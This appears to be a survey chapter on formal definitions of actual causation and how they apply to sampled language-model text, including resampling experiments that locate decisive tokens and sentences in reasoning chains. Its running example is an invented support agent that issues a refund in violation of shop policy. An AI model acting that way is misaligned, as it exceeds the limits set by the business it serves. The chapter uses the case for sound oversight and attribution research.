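The engineer flipped the switch, so $F = 1$, $R = 1$, $L = 0$ and the train arrived. If we freeze $L$ at 0 and set $F$ to 0, the train goes down neither track and does not arrive, so the flip is a cause.

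Halpern's remedy is to ignore scenarios that are less normal than what actually happened, such as a train not going left when the switch is set to the left. But it is also abnormal for a boy with perfect aim to throw at an intact bottle and miss. Anyone who uses normality to dismiss the switch as a cause needs a reason not to dismiss Suzy's throw in the same way.

Hall argued that people use "cause" in two senses. One is dependence, where the outcome would have been different if the cause had been, and the other is production, where the cause brought about the outcome through a chain of events. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses this distinction to contrast the cases. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, although the shattering did not depend on it. Freezing one track can make the arrival depend on the railway switch, but the switch only determined which of two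 routes led to an arrival that was going to happen anyway.

### Two attempts to add production

In 2018, Beckers and Vennekens proposed a definition that requires the cause to produce the outcome and its alternative not to produce it. This rules out flipping the switch, since the train also reaches its destination if the switch is left alone. Unfortunately, it also rules out Suzy's throw, because her not throwing would have led Billy to shatter the bottle.

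Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, weakened the second requirement. The result builds on the NESS test, with an exact meaning for "sufficient":

1. A set of facts is sufficient for an outcome if putting those facts into the outcome's own equation guarantees it, whatever values the other variables take.
2. An event directly NESS-causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual facts that is sufficient for the outcome and would not be without it.
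3. An event NESS-causes an outcome along a path if a chain of such direct steps connects them.
4. An event is a counterfactual NESS cause if it NESS-causes the outcome along some path, and if for some alternative to the event, the alternative would not have NESS-caused the outcome using only variables on that path.

Suzy's throw leads to the shattering by making her rock hit the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit and shattered the bottle instead. His hit is not on the path from her throw to the shattering, so her throw counts as a cause. The problem is that flipping the railway switch also counts as a cause of the train's arrival. The train arrives by the right-hand track if the switch is flipped and by the left-hand track otherwise, so the flip makes a difference to the route, which is all the definition requires.

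Lee and Bareinboim try to exclude the switch while keeping Suzy. In their definition, $X = x$ causes $Y = y$ if there is an alternative value $x'$, together with a (possibly empty) set $\vec{W}$ of other variables and values $\vec{w}'$ for them, that satisfies three conditions:

- C1, dependence: $Y_{x',\vec{w}'} \neq y$. The outcome changes when we set $X$ to $x'$ and $\vec{W}$ to $\vec{w}'$, and no smaller set of changes would have done it.
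- C2, production: There is a path from $X$ to $Y$ on which every intermediate variable changes its value and is itself a cause of the outcome.
- C3, asymmetry: If $X$ had been $x'$, then $x'$ would not have satisfied C1 and C2 for the same outcome.

The main innovation is the choice of $\vec{W}$. Halpern lets us hold any other variable fixed, but only at its actual value. Lee and Bareinboim let us set the variables in $\vec{W}$ to any value, but $\vec{W}$ can include only variables that changing $X$ would not affect. Both railway tracks depend on the switch, so neither can be in $\vec{W}$. With nothing else to adjust, the train arrives whichever way the switch is set, so C1 fails and the switch is not a cause.

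To test Suzy's throw, we can set Billy's to 0, because his doesn't depend on hers. If neither throws, the bottle survives, and both changes are needed, which satisfies C1. The path through Suzy's hit satisfies C2. C3 holds because, if she had not thrown, throwing could never have saved the bottle. Billy's throw fails C2 because its only path runs through $BH$, which is 0 whether he throws or not. With the two fires, we can set the southern fire to 0 when testing the northern one, and vice versa, so each fire is a cause by itself.

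Lee and Bareinboim compare the definitions in a table, which also includes Beckers's 2025 version for models whose equations allow more than one result. They consider it correct to call Suzy's throw and both fires causes, but not the switch.

| Definition | Switch | Preemption | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Pearl, all versions | Wrong | Right | Right (2015 version: only as a joint cause) |
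| Beckers and Vennekens, 2018 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Counterfactual NESS | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Beckers's 2025 version | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Productive actual causation | Right | Right | Right |

### Same equations, different stories

Whether the bottom row is clean depends on what counts as preemption. In the bottle case, Billy throws and his rock arrives too late. Suppose instead that Billy sees Suzy throw and so doesn't throw his own rock. Lee and Bareinboim classify this as a switch, because Suzy's throw now determines which child breaks the bottle. Under their definition, her throw did not cause the shattering.

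Many people would disagree. Beckers discusses a similar story in which a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. Beckers finds it "intuitively clear" that the trainee's shot caused the death, and uses these equations:

$$\text{Supervisor} = \lnot\text{Trainee}, \qquad \text{Victim} = \text{Trainee} \lor \text{Supervisor}$$

Lee and Bareinboim use the same equations, with the variables renamed, for a switch that controls a light both directly and through a relay, and conclude that the switch is not a cause. A definition that uses only the equations must give the same result for the trainee and the switch, so it cannot match both papers' conclusions.

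Lee and Bareinboim conclude that the difference between preemption and switching depends on how we model the case, and that no definition can distinguish them on its own. If we treat Billy as part of the background and leave out the hits, the bottle shatters whether or not Suzy throws, so the model describes a switch. To distinguish the two, the model needs either intermediate variables that trace how the outcome came about, such as the two hits, or an outcome variable that records how it happened.

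Their example of the second approach is a file server to which two users, Alice and Bob, both send a file. If the server keeps the first file and that file is Alice's, Alice alone is the cause of its being stored. If later files overwrite earlier ones, Bob alone is the cause of his file being there. If the server merges the files, both users are causes of the merged file. If we ask only why there is any file at all, the outcome is overdetermined. The definitions agree in every version, so the answer depends mostly on which question we ask.

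They also offer a remedy borrowed from the law on intervening acts. If we label Billy's decision to hold back as a free choice, we can cut its dependence on Suzy and treat it as fixed, and her throw becomes a cause again. This is awkward to apply to a language model, because someone would have to decide which of its outputs are free choices, and a court would probably say that none are.

The definitions are scored against intuitions about examples, so a perfect score is weak evidence for a definition if specialists revise their views on the central examples. Beckers reports near-agreement about the stories of the trainee and the engineer, but wide disagreement about which equations represent them. Two philosophers, Andreas and Günther, have published seven definitions in seven papers. According to Beckers, they first held that preemption and switches differ in structure, and later that they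 differ in what is normal.

### Switches in generated text

A switch in generated text might be a sentence that chooses between two ways of doing the same harm. Suppose the support agent from the invented refund case is already certain to pay. It then writes that it will credit the customer's card, but it could have written that it would send a bank transfer. Either payment would cost the shop the same amount and violate its policy.

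Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the sentence is a cause of the loss if the card payment and the transfer are separate variables, because we can then hold the transfer fixed at "did not happen", but not if a single variable records the method of payment. The counterfactual NESS definition also counts the sentence as a cause when the variables are separate, because the alternative would have used a different route. The productive definition does not count it as a cause, because both payments depend on the sentence.

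For someone who wants to prevent the loss, the productive definition gives the better answer, because changing the sentence would not have saved any money. Redrawing the sentence would support the same answer, since the probability of a loss is the same whichever method the agent picks, but this test would also suggest that Suzy's throw did nothing. The sentence matters to an accountant who wants to know why the money left through the card system, and if we define the outcome as a wrongful card payment, the sentence passes even the but-for test. It would also have mattered if the shop had disabled bank transfers. So when a developer blocks one route to a harm, a choice that previously made no difference can become decisive.

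### The cost of finding causes

Even with a finished model, finding causes can take a lot of computation. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete. Given the right set of variables to freeze, we can quickly check that the event is a cause, but no known method finds such a set quickly in every case. The number of possible sets doubles with each added variable. Allowing joint causes makes the problem somewhat harder, and the earlier versions of the definition are harder still.

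Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, give the first method proven to find every actual cause of an outcome and nothing else. In the worst case it needs on the order of $3^a$ checks, where $a$ is the number of variables that can affect the outcome, because each variable can be part of the candidate cause, frozen, or left alone. That is about 14 million checks for 15 variables, the largest number they tested, and about $10^{19}$ for 40. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers faster algorithms that approximate the full set of causes, with a trade-off between quality and speed.

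Lee and Bareinboim show that applying their definition takes much less computation when each variable depends directly on only a few others and the chains between them are short. With at most three direct inputs per variable, their program typically took less than a second on 20 variables. A language model's output does not naturally meet these conditions, because the model processes all the preceding text before it generates the next word. Step 40 of an agent's run may depend directly on all 39 earlier steps.

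An investigator would therefore first have to reduce a run to a few variables, as the refund example does. With four or five variables, the computation is trivial. Writing equations that describe the model correctly is harder, and all of these methods take the equations as given. The equations must also be deterministic, but the refund agent paid only 85% of the time after writing that it would.

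## Can these definitions be applied to text that is sampled at random?

In the rock-throwing model, the equations determine that Billy's rock hits the bottle if Suzy does not throw. No such equation determines a language model's next word. If we change a sentence in its text, the model gives only a probability for each possible next token, so it could have continued in many ways.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes interventional questions from counterfactual ones, which researchers often conflate. An interventional question is about what tends to happen when we make a change, and we can answer it with repeated runs. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened on one past occasion if we had made the change then. The output on that occasion depended on a particular random draw, so we have to decide whether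 to keep the same draw in the imagined case. This problem doesn't arise at temperature zero, because the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, there are two main ways to handle it.

### Keeping the random draw

We can treat the draw as part of the background, like the fact that both children intend to throw. The background then contains hidden numbers, fixed for the run, and together with those numbers the text so far determines the next token. The equations are deterministic again, so the definitions from the previous section apply. Ravfogel and colleagues worked this out at the same time as Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. Both groups used the Gumbel-max method:

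1. Compute the probability $p_i$ of each token in the vocabulary.
2. For each token, draw an independent random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, for which $\Pr(g \le x) = e^{-e^{-x}}$.
3. Write the token with the highest value of $\log p_i + g_i$.

The software then picks each token with probability exactly $p_i$, so its output looks the same as ordinary sampling. To find what the model would have written after a change, we recompute the probabilities from the changed text, add the same $g_i$ as before, and again pick the token with the highest result.

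Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token so they can regenerate the noise later. Ravfogel and colleagues start from finished text with no such record. They sample from the noise values that would have led the model to produce that text, which requires the model's scores for the whole vocabulary.

The method favours the token the model originally chose. After a change, it can switch to another token only if that token's probability has grown by a larger factor, or shrunk by a smaller one, than the original token's. This property is called counterfactual stability. Chatzi and colleagues illustrated it with a story written by a small model, Llama 3 8B, in which a Captain Lyra finds a treasure island and ends up alone. They changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and let the model continue. The story departed from the original after a few words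 when they used fresh random draws. When they reused the saved noise, the next sentence stayed the same word for word, but Maeve then wished for her lost love and got him back.

Reusing the saved noise keeps each choice of token close to the original, but the ending may still differ. Across thousands of altered answers from two small models, the saved noise kept the text closer to the original on average than fresh draws did. But Ravfogel and colleagues point out that small differences in wording add up quickly. In an agent's run of 40 steps, the saved noise may do little to keep the outcome the same.

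### Running the model again

Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we don't need hidden numbers at all. On this view the choice of token is simply random, and a run tells us only that this text led to this token on this occasion. It tells us nothing about what a different text would have led to. To find out what the model might have written in reply to a different prompt, we just run it on that prompt:

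$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the actual prompt and output, $x^*$ is the changed prompt, and $P^*$ is the probability that the output would have been $y^*$. The actual output $y$ does not appear on the right-hand side.

Beckers proves this from the rule that a later value carries over to the imagined case only if everything it directly depends on stays the same. In a language model, each token depends on all the text before it, so changing the prompt changes the input to every later token, and none of those tokens carries over. The theorem concerns prompts, but the same reasoning applies to a change partway through an output, where running the model again amounts to resampling from that point.

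One objection is that computers do not produce truly random numbers, so there is a fact about what the software would have done. Beckers replies that this fact depends on details nobody cares about. If the random numbers come from the computer's clock, for instance, the answer for the same prompt could differ between Tuesday and Wednesday. In practice, anyone who can use a model can also run it again, but companies that sell access to their models rarely expose how they sample.

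### Would the agent still have paid?

Suppose an agent writes "refund" with probability 0.6 and "refuse" with probability 0.4. If the prompt included a reminder of the shop's policy, the probabilities would be 0.3 and 0.7. In one run without the reminder, the agent wrote "refund". Would it have written "refund" in that run if the reminder had been there?

With only two options, the Gumbel-max method is equivalent to drawing a single hidden number $V$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent writes "refund" if $V$ is below the probability of a refund. Because the agent wrote "refund" when that probability was 0.6, $V$ must have been below 0.6. With the reminder, the agent would refund only if $V$ were below 0.3, which is half of that range, so it would still have refunded with probability 0.5. If it had refused, $V$ would have been above 0.6, and it would certainly still have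 refused with the reminder. A fresh draw doesn't depend on what the agent originally wrote, so it gives 0.3 for a refund and 0.7 for a refusal in both cases.

| Method | If it refunded, chance it would still refund | If it refused, chance it would still refuse | Share of all runs with a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Fresh draw | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Reversed hidden number | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
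| Fresh draw limited by stability | 0.3 | 1 | 0.18 |

The third row shows that the hidden numbers alone do not determine the answer. Suppose the software reversed how it used $V$ when the reminder was present, writing "refund" if $V$ was above 0.7. The agent would still refund 30% of the time, but every run that ended in a refund without the reminder would end in a refusal with it. No experiment on the model's outputs could distinguish this from the first row. Recording a model's random numbers is therefore enough to repeat a run exactly, but not to say what would have happened with different text, unless we also fix how the software uses the numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the Gumbel method based on precedent, since psychologists and economists have long modelled human choices in a similar way.

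Beckers also objects that the Gumbel method favours some options for no good reason when there are more than two. In one example, the changed situation leaves two possible results with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and the method shifts them to 0.35 and 0.65. To get stability without this side effect, Beckers proposes ruling out the options that stability forbids and drawing afresh from the rest. The last row applies this proposal to the refund. Averaged over all runs, the proposal implies that the agent would refund 18% of the time with the reminder, but the true figure is 30%.

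If a court asked whether the reminder would more likely than not have prevented this refund, the two main methods would give different answers. The chance of prevention is 0.7 with a fresh draw but exactly 0.5 with the Gumbel method, and the standard requires more than 0.5.

A shop deciding whether to add the reminder needs the fresh draw, because it wants to know how often the agent will pay in the future. It should compare fresh runs with the reminder to fresh runs without it, which gives a drop in the refund rate from 0.6 to 0.3. If it tested the reminder only on the runs that went wrong, 70% of them would end in a refusal, but 40% would do so even without the reminder, because the model gets another chance.

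The same effect makes a single fresh draw unreliable for judging whether a change mattered on one occasion. Beckers gives the example of a variable that takes one of a thousand values with equal probability, whatever its input. If we change the input, a fresh draw will almost certainly give a different value, although the input has no influence. The stable methods keep the original value, so they suit someone who wants to separate the effect of a change from luck. Chatzi and colleagues also suggest them for a user who wants to alter a few words of a text and keep the rest similar. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the recovered noise to control how closely a new text follows a reference text. But Beckers thinks stability is the wrong bias for explaining an output, because that involves looking for small changes to the input that make the output very different, and stability makes those harder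 to find.

### The unit and the alternative

Both methods require us to define the event. Suppose the agent in the invented refund case wrote "Certainly, I will grant the refund." If we test single tokens, "Certainly" may be the cause, because a model that has written it will seldom go on to refuse. Resampling "grant" would mostly produce "approve" or "issue", with the same result, so the word that states the decision would seem not to matter. If we test whole sentences, the decision to refund is the cause, and we don't need to identify which word in it was responsible.

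In *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, Park and Zhou (2025) argue that tokens often lack the kind of meaning that causal claims need. They instead define effects at the level of events, which are properties a text either has or lacks, such as "this text is about politics". The event "the agent says it will pay" covers every wording of that decision. Under their basic definition, such an event has an effect if even one wording changes the probability of the outcome by any amount, so they add measures of strength. *Causality Without Causal Models* makes the choice of unit part of the definition, so that one event is a cause of another only with respect to a chosen language for describing events.

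The size of an effect also depends on the alternative it is measured against. In the refund case, the agent's decision to pay raised the probability of a wrongful refund from 0.10 to 0.85, but the 0.10 includes runs in which the agent makes the same decision. If it decides to pay in 10% of runs, those runs account for 0.085 of the 0.10, and the probability in the remaining runs is only about 0.017. So the effect is 0.75 compared with an ordinary redraw, 0.83 compared with a redraw that excludes decisions to pay, and probably zero compared with a paraphrase of the decision.

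Park and Zhou measure an event's effect by comparing the chance of an outcome when the event is forced with its ordinary chance. In their example, a traveller has a 0.625% chance of paying 1,000 Swiss francs for an accident. Making the traveller go without insurance raises this chance to 1.5%, and making them buy insurance lowers it to zero. Being uninsured therefore adds 0.875 percentage points compared with the ordinary chance, but 1.5 points compared with being insured. When Chatzi and colleagues tested how far texts diverge, they excluded the original token and redrew from the other likely ones. None of these comparisons is wrong, but a claim that a sentence caused a failure is incomplete unless it specifies what the sentence is being compared with.

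### Freezing later text

We also have to choose what to hold fixed after the change. Halpern's definition lets us hold later events at their actual values, which is why Suzy's throw counts as a cause even though Billy's throw was a backup.

These definitions sometimes work well for text. Chatzi and colleagues asked models to invent people and list their attributes in a fixed order, with sex before occupation and occupation before income. They then changed a person's sex. They measured the direct effect on income by keeping the attributes in between the same, and the total effect by letting the model rewrite them. With Llama 3 8B, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they were changed to women, and the total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect did. The attributes that were kept still made sense after the change, because a woman can have the same occupation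 as a man.

Freezing the later text works less well in the refund run. Suppose that after its decision the agent wrote, "As I have approved the refund, I will now issue it." If we change the decision to a refusal and freeze this sentence, the text contradicts itself. The model might write that sentence after a refusal once in ten thousand runs, or never. We can still force the sentence in and let the model continue, but we will mostly learn how the model handles contradictions, not how the decision affected the original run.

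This was less of a problem with the bottle, because the equation gives the result if Billy's rock misses. With a language model, we have to run the model on the odd text, which may be unlike anything in its training. There are also far more events to freeze. Halpern's definition needs only one set of frozen events that makes the outcome go away, and a run with 40 later sentences has about a trillion sets. If the random draws are fixed too, some combination could probably change the outcome after almost any earlier change, so the definition might count nearly everything as a cause.

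Halpern's advice to ignore scenarios less normal than what happened is easier to follow here than in the rock and train examples, because we can compute how likely the model is to write the frozen sentence after the change. We could then refuse to freeze anything too improbable. It is also safer to freeze facts that do not depend on the model, such as the date of an order in the shop's database. But these limits would rule out some scenarios that reveal a preempted backup. Beckers's rule avoids contradictory text by freezing nothing after the change, but on its own it would fail to identify Suzy's throw as a cause.

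### Causes that might have made a difference

To recover such causes, Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, proposes a definition for models whose equations allow several results. It has two parts:

- An outcome counterfactually depends on an event if, had the event been different, the outcome *might* have been different.
- An event is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome counterfactually depends on it in the original model or in some structural simplification of it.

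A structural simplification removes one or more arrows from the diagram of what affects what, so that some variables no longer influence others even indirectly. An equation that loses an input then allows every result it could have given for any value of that input. In the bottle case, we remove the arrow from Billy's hit to the shattering. The bottle still shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, but if her rock does not hit, it may or may not shatter. Without her throw the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because it could affect the bottle only through the arrow we removed.

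In this procedure, we stop assuming that we know what Billy's rock would have done, but we don't require it to miss. This seems to suit text better than forcing in a sentence the model would not write. Dropping the same kind of assumption explains why the definition counts the railway switch as a cause. If we remove the arrow from the left-hand track to the arrival, the train might not have arrived without the flip.

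The word "might" makes this definition too broad for sampled text, where almost anything has some probability. In the refund case, the order lookup left the probability of a wrongful refund at 0.10. If the agent had done something else at that step, everything afterwards would have been sampled again, and the refund might not have happened, and probably would not have. The lookup is therefore a cause under this definition, and so is nearly every word the agent wrote before it issued the refund. Beckers leaves a version with probabilities to future work.

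*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) tries to combine Halpern's approach with Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the event, given that both happened. For the missing reminder, this probability is the 0.5 or 0.7 calculated above. Using probabilities separates strong causes from trivial ones, but we still have to decide what to do with the original draw.

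### Where do the equations come from?

All of these definitions assume that we already have a complete model of the case. Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026), in *From Type to Token*, object that the Halpern–Pearl account defines a cause given the equations for an individual, but doesn't explain how to get those equations. Estimates usually come from populations, and an average over many people may describe none of them. They cite an argument by Baetu that we can know what caused a single event only by comparing groups, as when we blame one person's cancer on smoking because smokers get cancer more often. They accept that we need such comparisons to know the cause, but maintain that the effect itself belongs to the individual. They propose representing each individual's possible histories as a network, which records only whether an outcome is possible. A separate statistical method has to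 supply the size of the effect, so the network alone would have the same problem with sampled text as Beckers's "might".

The objection is weaker for language models than for patients, because a developer can resample a model from the same word a thousand times, while a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The population then consists of copies of a single case. A developer who has the model's weights doesn't need to estimate token probabilities, because the network computes them exactly.

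The same difficulty arises when we group tokens into steps that people can reason about. To find that a decision to refund leads to a payment 85% of the time, someone has to define what counts as such a decision, collect runs that contain one, and count the payments, because the figure can't be read directly from any part of the network. The figure may also vary with the wording of the decision and everything that came before it, so a figure from one run may not hold in the next.

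## How are decisive tokens and sentences found by experiment?

A developer who can rerun a model can look for decisive moments by measuring the probability of an outcome at many points in a run and seeing where it changes. Most researchers who do this use mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions, because a program can check the final answer.

### From a fixed text to a curve

The basic experiment goes like this:

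1. Generate one complete output and keep it. This is the base output.
2. Choose where to test it, for example after every token or every sentence.
3. Resample from each of these points.
4. Grade the rollouts and estimate the outcome probability at each point.
5. Put the estimates in order, which gives a curve, and compute the change across each token or sentence:

$$\Delta_t = \hat{p}_t - \hat{p}_{t-1}$$

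If the estimate $\hat{p}$ rises from 0.10 before a sentence to 0.85 after it, that sentence is a forking point. After a real jump, the estimate usually stays near its new level at the points that follow, whereas if a single estimate is thrown off by chance, the next one returns to about the old level.

Bigelow and colleagues introduced a token-by-token version, Forking Paths Analysis, in December 2024. At each position, they sampled continuations after each token the model was fairly likely to write next, and weighted the results by that token's probability. Because those probabilities are known exactly, only the continuations add noise. On one trivia question, GPT-3.5's most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token of its reasoning, after which it was Mia Sara. The forks they found included words with obvious content, such as a year, as well as punctuation marks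 and a choice between "that" and "who".

A curve along the base output can miss alternatives that the model was unlikely to choose. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of writing a token that would certainly lead to a refund, and every other token leads to a refusal. If the base output contains one of the other tokens, the probability of a refund falls from 5% to 0% at that point, a change small enough to overlook on the curve. Bigelow and colleagues therefore also compared the base token with each alternative directly, and used these comparisons to estimate the chance that a run would reach a given token without first sampling one that led to a different outcome.

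### Searching by halves

Testing every token is slow. In the same month, Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, described a quicker method called pivotal token search, which they used to make training data for a Microsoft model. It works by repeatedly dividing the text:

1. Estimate the chance of a correct answer at the start and end of a stretch of text.
2. If the two estimates differ by less than a chosen threshold, stop searching that stretch.
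3. Otherwise, split the stretch in two and repeat from step 1 with each part.
4. When a stretch is down to one token and its two ends still differ by the threshold or more, record the token as pivotal.

In an invented example, a text has eight tokens and the threshold is 0.2. The chance of success is 0.40 at the start and 0.90 at the end, so we split the text after token 4, where the estimate is 0.42. The estimate barely changes over the first half, so we drop that half. We split the second half after token 6 and get 0.91, so the rise lies in tokens 5 and 6. The estimate after token 5 is 0.41, which makes token 6 pivotal. We have tested five points instead of nine. In a text of about 4,000 tokens with a single jump, this method avoids far more tests, because about 12 rounds of halving are enough.

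The method can miss tokens whose effects cancel out. If token 2 had cut the chance of success to 0.05 and token 3 had restored it, we would have dropped the first half without examining its tokens. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves in more or less one direction.

Their main example is an answer by GPT-4o to a problem about the roots of a cubic equation, with 529 rollouts after each token. When the model wrote that a coefficient corresponds to the "negative" of a product, its chance of success rose from 0.42 to 0.93. It had only a 0.31 chance of writing that word, and was more likely to write "product". Since the overall chance of success was 0.42, the averaging rule implies that the other tokens led to a correct answer only about 19% of the time. A few words later, the model began a formula with the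 unlikely token "(a", and its chance of success fell from 0.95 to 0.71, though its final answer was still correct.

Neither of these tokens was an error or a correction of one. Abdin and colleagues found that pivotal tokens are often legitimate choices that suit the model better or worse. In another problem, the model could clear fractions by "cross-multiplying" or by "multiplying both sides by" the denominators. Both methods are valid, so a human marker would have no reason to flag either phrase, but the model made fewer mistakes after choosing to cross-multiply.

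### Redrawing whole sentences

Individual tokens are often too small to mean much, as "grant" and "approve" showed, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled sentences in *Thought Anchors*. They tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and picked ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They kept one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each problem. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They drew 100 rollouts at each sentence and ignored the later part of a chain, where more than 98% of rollouts already gave the same answer.

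Redrawn sentences have the same drawback when the model would nearly always write a paraphrase of the original. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only replacements that differed enough from it. Their measure, counterfactual importance, is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ is the one that replaces it. $A$ is the final answer when the model continues from the original sentence, and $A'$ is the final answer when it continues from a replacement. The sign $\not\approx$ means "not similar to". $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

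$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q] = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they become more different. In the refund case, the agent pays 85% of the time after its decision and 10% of the time after an ordinary redraw, which gives a divergence of 1.40. If we exclude redraws in which the agent decides to pay anyway, the 10% falls to about 1.7% and the divergence rises to 1.78. The measure has no sign, so a sentence that corrects an answer can score as highly as one that makes it wrong.

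Bogdan and colleagues judged similarity by using a small model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists. They set the cut-off at 0.8, the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different, whatever they mean. "I will grant the refund" and "I will not grant the refund" may also score as similar because they share most of their words. When the next sentence is highly predictable, few replacements differ enough to pass the filter, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than ten. The filter applies only to the replacement sentence, so the original point may still appear a few sentences later.

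Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step had high counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less, although they made up more than half of the text. The pattern was the same when the team repeated the experiment on the same ten problems with an 8-billion-parameter model from another family.

### Forcing an answer gives a different ranking

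An older way to measure a sentence's importance, which takes less compute, is to stop the model before and after the sentence and make it answer each time. Bogdan and colleagues did this on the same chains by adding the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and sampling 100 answers at each point. By this measure, the most important sentences were the calculations.

The two rankings differ because forcing an answer measures what the model can already work out from the text so far, while resampling measures how much redrawing a sentence changes the final answer. A long multiplication greatly changes what the model can work out, since the model can't give the product before computing it. But once the model has decided to multiply, it will almost always do so, and redrawing the multiplication leads to the same answer. Resampling therefore assigns the effect to the earlier sentence in which the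 model chose the method.

One problem asks how many binary digits there are in the base-16 number 66666. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, which would give 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Most of the computation that produced the correct answer of 19 came later, so forcing the model to answer did not reveal that sentence 13 mattered.

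Which measure to use depends on what the overseer wants to do. An overseer who wants to redirect a run needs the sentence that set its course, which resampling identifies. Forced answers may be more useful for finding when the model had enough information to act, or when its working first contained a mistake.

### Links between sentences

The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues compared rollouts in which the model kept an earlier sentence with rollouts in which it replaced that sentence with a different one, and measured how often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appeared in each group. In a problem about page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chance of one later check by 0.32. A sentence that added up a subtotal lowered the chance of another check by 0.22. Neither figure measures whether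 the checks changed the answer.

These are total effects, which include any influence that passes through the text in between. To isolate direct links between sentences, the team used attention suppression. Attention is the part of the network that lets the model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The team blocked all attention to one sentence without changing the text, then measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed.

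The results agreed only modestly with those from resampling. The average rank correlation was 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, although it was positive in 19 of the 20 chains. For sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should dominate, it was 0.34. We would expect some disagreement, because the methods measure different things and the rollouts are noisy. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so a large change might be a result of that unusual state. The correlation suggests that both methods detect something real, but it is too low for one to replace the other.

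### What the curves look like

*Thought Anchors* covers only 20 chains. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* uses a broader sample from AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, with 128 rollouts at each point tested. The chance of success must rise on average along chains that end correctly, but individual chains can differ. The table gives the share of correct chains with each feature, for problems the model did not always solve.

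| Model | Steady rise throughout | Very late rise from near zero | Sharp rise | Sharp fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 14% | 62% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 15% | 6% | 46% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 17% | 5% | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 10% | 55% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 0% | 36% | 18% |

The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. For every model, fewer than half of the correct chains rose steadily. This is a problem for pivotal token search, which can overlook a fall followed by a recovery.

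Some sharp rises in the chance of success make sense to a human reader, as when a model identifies a symmetry in the problem, but others do not. One small model's chance of success barely changed as it derived and simplified a system of two equations and solved for the first unknown. The chance jumped only when the model put that value into the other equation and added the two results, which most people would find easier. In chains with a very late rise, the model had usually guessed. In one of these, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length without improving its chances, then gave the correct answer while stating that its working did not support it.

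A reviewer who looked for the hardest or most impressive step would therefore often pick the wrong one. But the decisive steps partly carry over between models. When Qwen3-0.6B continued from the first 20% of a chain written by a stronger model, it solved problems that it could not solve by itself, even when the stronger model came from a different company.

### How many forks are false?

Random variation in the rollouts can also produce jumps. Suppose the true probability stays at 0.5 and we draw 100 rollouts at each point. The standard error of each estimate is then 0.05. A jump is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is $0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.07$. Using the normal approximation, we can work out how many false forks to expect in a text where the true probability never changes.

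| Change that counts as a fork | Chance at each point | False forks in 4,000 tokens | False forks in 144 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.1 | 16% | About 630 | About 23 |
| More than 0.2 | 0.5% | About 19 | About 0.7 |
| More than 0.3 | 0.002% | About 0.1 | Almost none |

A change of 0.1 between two sentences chosen in advance might be worth investigating, but the same change found by scanning thousands of tokens is very weak evidence of a real fork. Estimates are less noisy where the true probability is near 0 or 1, so most false forks will appear in the uncertain stretches, where we would also expect to find real ones.

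Halving the noise takes four times as many rollouts. Bigelow and colleagues generated 1.77 billion tokens for *Forking Fast* (August 2026), nearly nine million for each answer they analysed. An AI agent carried out the paper's research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

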